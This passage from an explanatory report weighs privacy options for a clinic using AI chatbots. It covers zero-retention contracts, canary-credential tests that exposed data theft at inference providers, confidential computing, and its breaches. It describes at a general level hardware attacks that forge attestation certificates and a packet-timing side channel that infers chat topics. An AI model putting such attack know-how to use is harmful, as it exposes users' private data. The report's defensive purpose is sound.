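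The small model costs about as much as the subscriptions, and the larger one nearly twice as much. Both server totals are probably low, because they use the lowest card price Galois gave in 2025 and leave out a spare server. With 100 staff, subscriptions would cost $108,000, and the larger model would be slightly cheaper if the same server could handle the load. With ten staff, subscriptions would cost $10,800, and even the small server would be hard to justify on price.

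Upkeep is the largest burden of running the small model, and it's easy to underestimate. Someone has to install security updates, manage accounts and test new models before staff use them. New models can also be awkward to run at first. Pinggy reports that the day after Inkling 2 Mini came out, most of its compressed files needed a special version of the software, and early users complained about overlong reasoning and agents stuck in loops.

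A server bought for today's models will probably run much better ones in two years, which is a reason not to wait for prices to fall. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the best open-weight model for a 128 GB laptop went from 10 points to 47 on the same index between May 2024 and May 2026, with no increase in the laptops' memory. However, a clinic that buys a server can't benefit from cheaper cloud prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score in the cloud had been dropping by a factor of five to ten each year.

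### When people give up on the local model

If Ines asks her local model about the tremor, gets a vague answer and pastes the same question into ChatGPT, OpenAI receives it anyway. She has spent time and perhaps money on the local model without gaining any privacy. She might even reveal more than if she had started with ChatGPT, because people often add details when a first attempt fails.

The same can happen across an office. Suppose the clinic's staff send 1,000 letters a month through the local model and paste one in ten into a personal chatbot account because its output was poor. A cloud provider then receives 100 patient letters a month, under consumer terms that the clinic never agreed to. Those are likely to be the longest and most complicated letters, with the most medical detail.

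A wrong answer that nobody notices can do more harm than a bad one that makes the user give up, even though no data goes to the cloud. For example, a local model might confidently tell Ines that a tremor in one hand is nothing to worry about, and she might then put off seeing a doctor.

The clinic can reduce both problems by testing the model on typical letters before it buys a server. It should also decide in advance what staff may do when the local model fails. It could let them write the letter themselves, remove the patient's details before using a cloud service, or use a rented private server that the clinic has approved. If staff are told only to try the local model again, some will use ChatGPT.

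## Can a cloud service be built so that its operator cannot read the data?

If a clinic's local model isn't good enough, its staff may need a cloud service that is safer than a personal chatbot account. Some companies promise by contract not to store business customers' data. Others use special hardware and published code to prevent even their own administrators from reading it. This gives stronger protection than a contract, but it can fail if the company sets it up badly or someone tampers with the hardware.

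### Contracts that limit storage

A consumer chatbot user relies on a privacy policy that the company can change. Businesses usually get better terms. Since March 2023, OpenAI hasn't trained on data from its API, the interface that connects other companies' software to its models, unless the customer opts in. It still normally logs prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

Zero data retention contracts rule out such logs, but OpenAI and Anthropic both require approval for these contracts, and both make exceptions:

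- Some features need storage. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.
- OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours, so that it can answer similar prompts faster.
- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and people review them. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its automated safety checks.
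- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, to investigate a severe risk. Its staff may then read flagged content.

Ines Varga can't get these terms with a personal subscription. Anthropic's zero-retention contracts don't cover any of its consumer plans, even the most expensive, or the ordinary Claude apps for businesses.

Zero retention kept customers' data out of the 2025 preservation order because OpenAI had not stored any of it. The court could perhaps have ordered OpenAI to start recording these customers' prompts and answers, but it didn't.

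The most capable models can come with worse privacy terms. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days of data storage for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, even when customers use them through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and put its business at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

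Both companies have since designed ways to look for misuse without their staff reading the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software checks them and sends any warnings to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system that sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The provider's software still processes the records, but a thief who broke into the provider's storage wouldn't find a month of the clinic's letters there. Anthropic is introducing its system in phases and lets eligible businesses use zero retention with the Fable models in the meantime.

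### Testing the promises with fake passwords

A customer can't see whether a provider discards a prompt, but can put a fake password in the prompt and watch for attempts to use it. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the security company Dragos did this with two million prompts. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake login for an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone used either, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from.

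At least three AI providers showed signs of data theft, and all three learned of the break-ins from Dragos. At one, thieves took every request that Dragos had sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the logins within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention. That setting limits what a provider keeps, but an intruder can copy prompts as they arrive.

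Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems had extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later said that its security software had stored web addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. It said it had switched this off on the affected routes and deleted the addresses.

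Many of these requests went through OpenRouter, a company that passes prompts on to other companies' models. OpenRouter reported in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of the model services it lists, some as a precaution. The findings didn't show a breach of OpenRouter itself. But every company that forwards a prompt can read it, so buying directly from the company that runs the model leaves fewer places where the prompt could leak.

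The test detects a theft only if someone tries the fake passwords. If nobody does, the provider could still have kept the prompts or lost them to a thief who has not yet used the passwords.

### Renting a server

The clinic could also rent a server with a powerful graphics card and run an open-weight model on it. No AI company would then receive the prompts, and the clinic would decide whether to save them. The hosting company's business is renting out machines, so it has less reason to collect prompts than a chatbot company that wants training data.

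The host could still read the clinic's data. It owns the machine and usually controls the software that divides it among customers, and that software can normally inspect each customer's memory. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because the text has to be readable while the model processes it. The clinic also has to secure the server itself, and an open Ollama server is as exposed in a data centre as at home.

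Renting can cost about as much as buying. If a suitable card rents for $3 an hour and the clinic uses it for 200 hours a month, the clinic pays $21,600 over three years, compared with about $19,000 to buy and power the small server for 50 staff. Leaving the rented card on all the time would cost about $79,000 over the same period. Someone has to maintain the software whether the clinic rents or buys.

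### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to keep the data from the host as well. It relies on processors that can encrypt part of their memory and prove which program is running there. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how AI providers use it. In outline, a request goes through these steps:

1. The provider publishes the program that will handle prompts, along with its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
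2. The protected machine starts the program and creates two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the machine, can decrypt it.
3. The processor measures the program's fingerprint and signs a certificate containing it and the public key. The signature can be traced back to the chip maker. This is called remote attestation.
4. The user's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
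5. The app encrypts the prompt with the public key. The machine decrypts it and runs the model, while the hardware keeps the working memory encrypted against the rest of the server.
6. The program encrypts the answer for the user and erases the prompt.

The hardware proves which program is running, but somebody has to read that program to confirm that it erases prompts and doesn't copy them elsewhere. Every update changes the program's fingerprint, so reviewers have to check it again. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, argues that such systems give stronger guarantees than policies alone but lists software updates among the challenges.

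### Who offers it

| Service | What it is for | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, 2024 | Apple's AI features, when a request is too demanding for the device | The software for every release, some source code, and a test version that runs on a Mac |
| Meta Private Processing, 2025 | AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries | Software fingerprints in a log kept by another company |
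| Google Private AI Compute, 2025 | AI features on Pixel phones | At launch, mainly an audit that Google had commissioned |
| OpenAI Private Inference, in testing since November 2026 | A small group of business customers | OpenAI promises independent checks |
| Phala and NEAR AI | Open-weight models | Source code and certificates |

Apple also sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. This makes it harder for an attacker who controls one server to direct a particular person's requests to it. Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious attacks on the system. But Apple designs the processors, runs the servers and certifies the hardware, so users must still trust it not to build a back door into the chips.

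Google hired the security company NCC Group to review its system in 2025. The reviewers found three flaws in the attestation software and a timing weakness in the part that hides users' addresses. The timing weakness could have helped to identify users under certain conditions. The reviewers judged that the design greatly limited the risk of exposure unless Google as a whole decided to break it.

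OpenAI's service is the most relevant to a business that wants a leading chatbot model. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing inside isolated hardware. As of late November, the service was still in early testing and had no price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), so Ines can't use it for her question about the tremor.

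### Break-ins at two private services

Phala, which runs only protected machines, was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter removed. Miller writes that the protection should have stopped the theft, but the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed it. The attack also breached Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware. A developer had previously reported a similar problem with Phala's live traffic.

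At NEAR AI, the protected hardware worked, but the program inside it had a security flaw. The software that served the models had an administrator function that could run code sent to it, and NEAR AI had never set a password for that function. A second fault let outside requests reach the function, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker used it to run malicious code. The certificate would have been correct throughout, because it identified the flawed program that NEAR AI had chosen to run.

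Publishing the code nearly prevented this. The company teemoon had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software versions since July and warned in August that the administrator functions had no password, but it missed the two faults that made an attack possible.

Venice, a service that resells access to protected models, also has a weakness that four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, missed. The user's app sends a key for encrypting the answer, but the key is outside the encrypted part of the message, in a part that Venice's server rewrites on every request. An insider could substitute their own key and read the answer. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these smaller services, and it covered just one component.

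### Attacks on the hardware

Attackers with physical access can sometimes defeat the processors' protections. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD servers. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys.

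Some of the stolen keys sign attestation certificates. With one of these, an attacker could run an unprotected machine and forge a certificate that it was protected. The researchers showed that this could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. An app can reduce the danger by accepting only certificates from processors known to be in the provider's data centres. Another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, used a $50 device on servers with an older type of memory.

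Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against people who tamper with the hardware. This is a serious gap because the operator has the easiest access to its own servers. Some attacks don't require opening the machine. StackWarp, published in January 2026, let whoever controlled an AMD server interfere with the programs in its protected area, though AMD had issued fixes.

The protection is still useful despite these attacks. An ordinary administrator or a remote hacker can't fit a device to a memory slot, and most employees would struggle to do so unnoticed. A court could order the operator to change its software, but the new version would have a different fingerprint, and the user's app would refuse it unless the operator published it. So to read prompts in a well-run system, the operator would need to tamper with the hardware, find a flaw, or publish software that others could inspect, rather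 than look in a log or type an administrator's command.

### What encrypted replies reveal

Even perfect protection inside the server doesn't hide the size and timing of the encrypted packets that leave it, each of which usually carries a few tokens of the answer. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, an attack that uses packet sizes and timing to guess a conversation's topic.

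Researchers trained software on encrypted replies from 28 models to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from other questions. For many models, it scored above 98% on a measure that combines missed conversations and false alarms. In a harder simulation, where only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic, the software found 5% to 20% of the target conversations for many models with no false alarms. An internet provider or a government could use this to pick out people to investigate.

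The eavesdropper has to choose a topic in advance and collect examples from the same model, so they can't use the attack to read an arbitrary chat. But they could train it to find people asking about Parkinson's disease.

Providers can add random amounts of filler, send several tokens together, or insert dummy packets. Each measure weakened the attack but did not stop it completely, and each uses more data or delays the answer. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI added defences after the researchers warned them, and Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to matter in practice. Users can also receive the whole answer at once if the service allows it.

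### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, a server can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Ines's laptop would encrypt her question, the server would run the model on the encrypted question, and only her laptop could decrypt the answer. She wouldn't need to trust the server's hardware or its operator to keep the question secret.

Computing on encrypted data is still far too slow for a chatbot. Each encrypted number takes up much more space than an ordinary one and takes far more work to calculate with. Simple steps such as comparing two numbers become long approximations, and the software must repeatedly clean up errors that build up in the encrypted data. In prototypes from early 2026, models with seven or eight billion weights took roughly half a minute or more per token on fast graphics cards. At 30 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take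 two and a half hours. Ines's laptop could run a model of that size without encryption and finish the same answer in about half a minute.

### Studying chats without exposing individuals

Providers also want to know what people use their chatbots for. They can learn this without staff reading anyone's conversations if they study or publish only differentially private statistics, which limit how much one person's data can change the result.

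Suppose a company wants to know how many users asked about Parkinson's disease last month. If it counts each user at most once, Ines can change the total by only one. The company adds a random number, usually close to zero, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. With an ε of 1, a true count of 40,000 would come out between 39,997 and 40,003 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for most business purposes. The privacy losses add up if the company repeats the count every month, so a user who asks about the disease each month could have a total ε of 12 after a year.

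Topics that nobody thought to count are harder to discover. Urania, a system Google researchers described in 2025, groups similar conversations and uses noisy counts to extract only fairly common keywords. A language model then describes each group from its keywords without seeing the conversations. This leaves out rare topics, which protects people with unusual problems but could hide a new kind of misuse.

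The software that does the counting still needs readable conversations. If it runs on the company's ordinary servers, users have to trust the company with the originals. They have to trust it less if the software runs inside protected hardware, as Google's keyboard system does.
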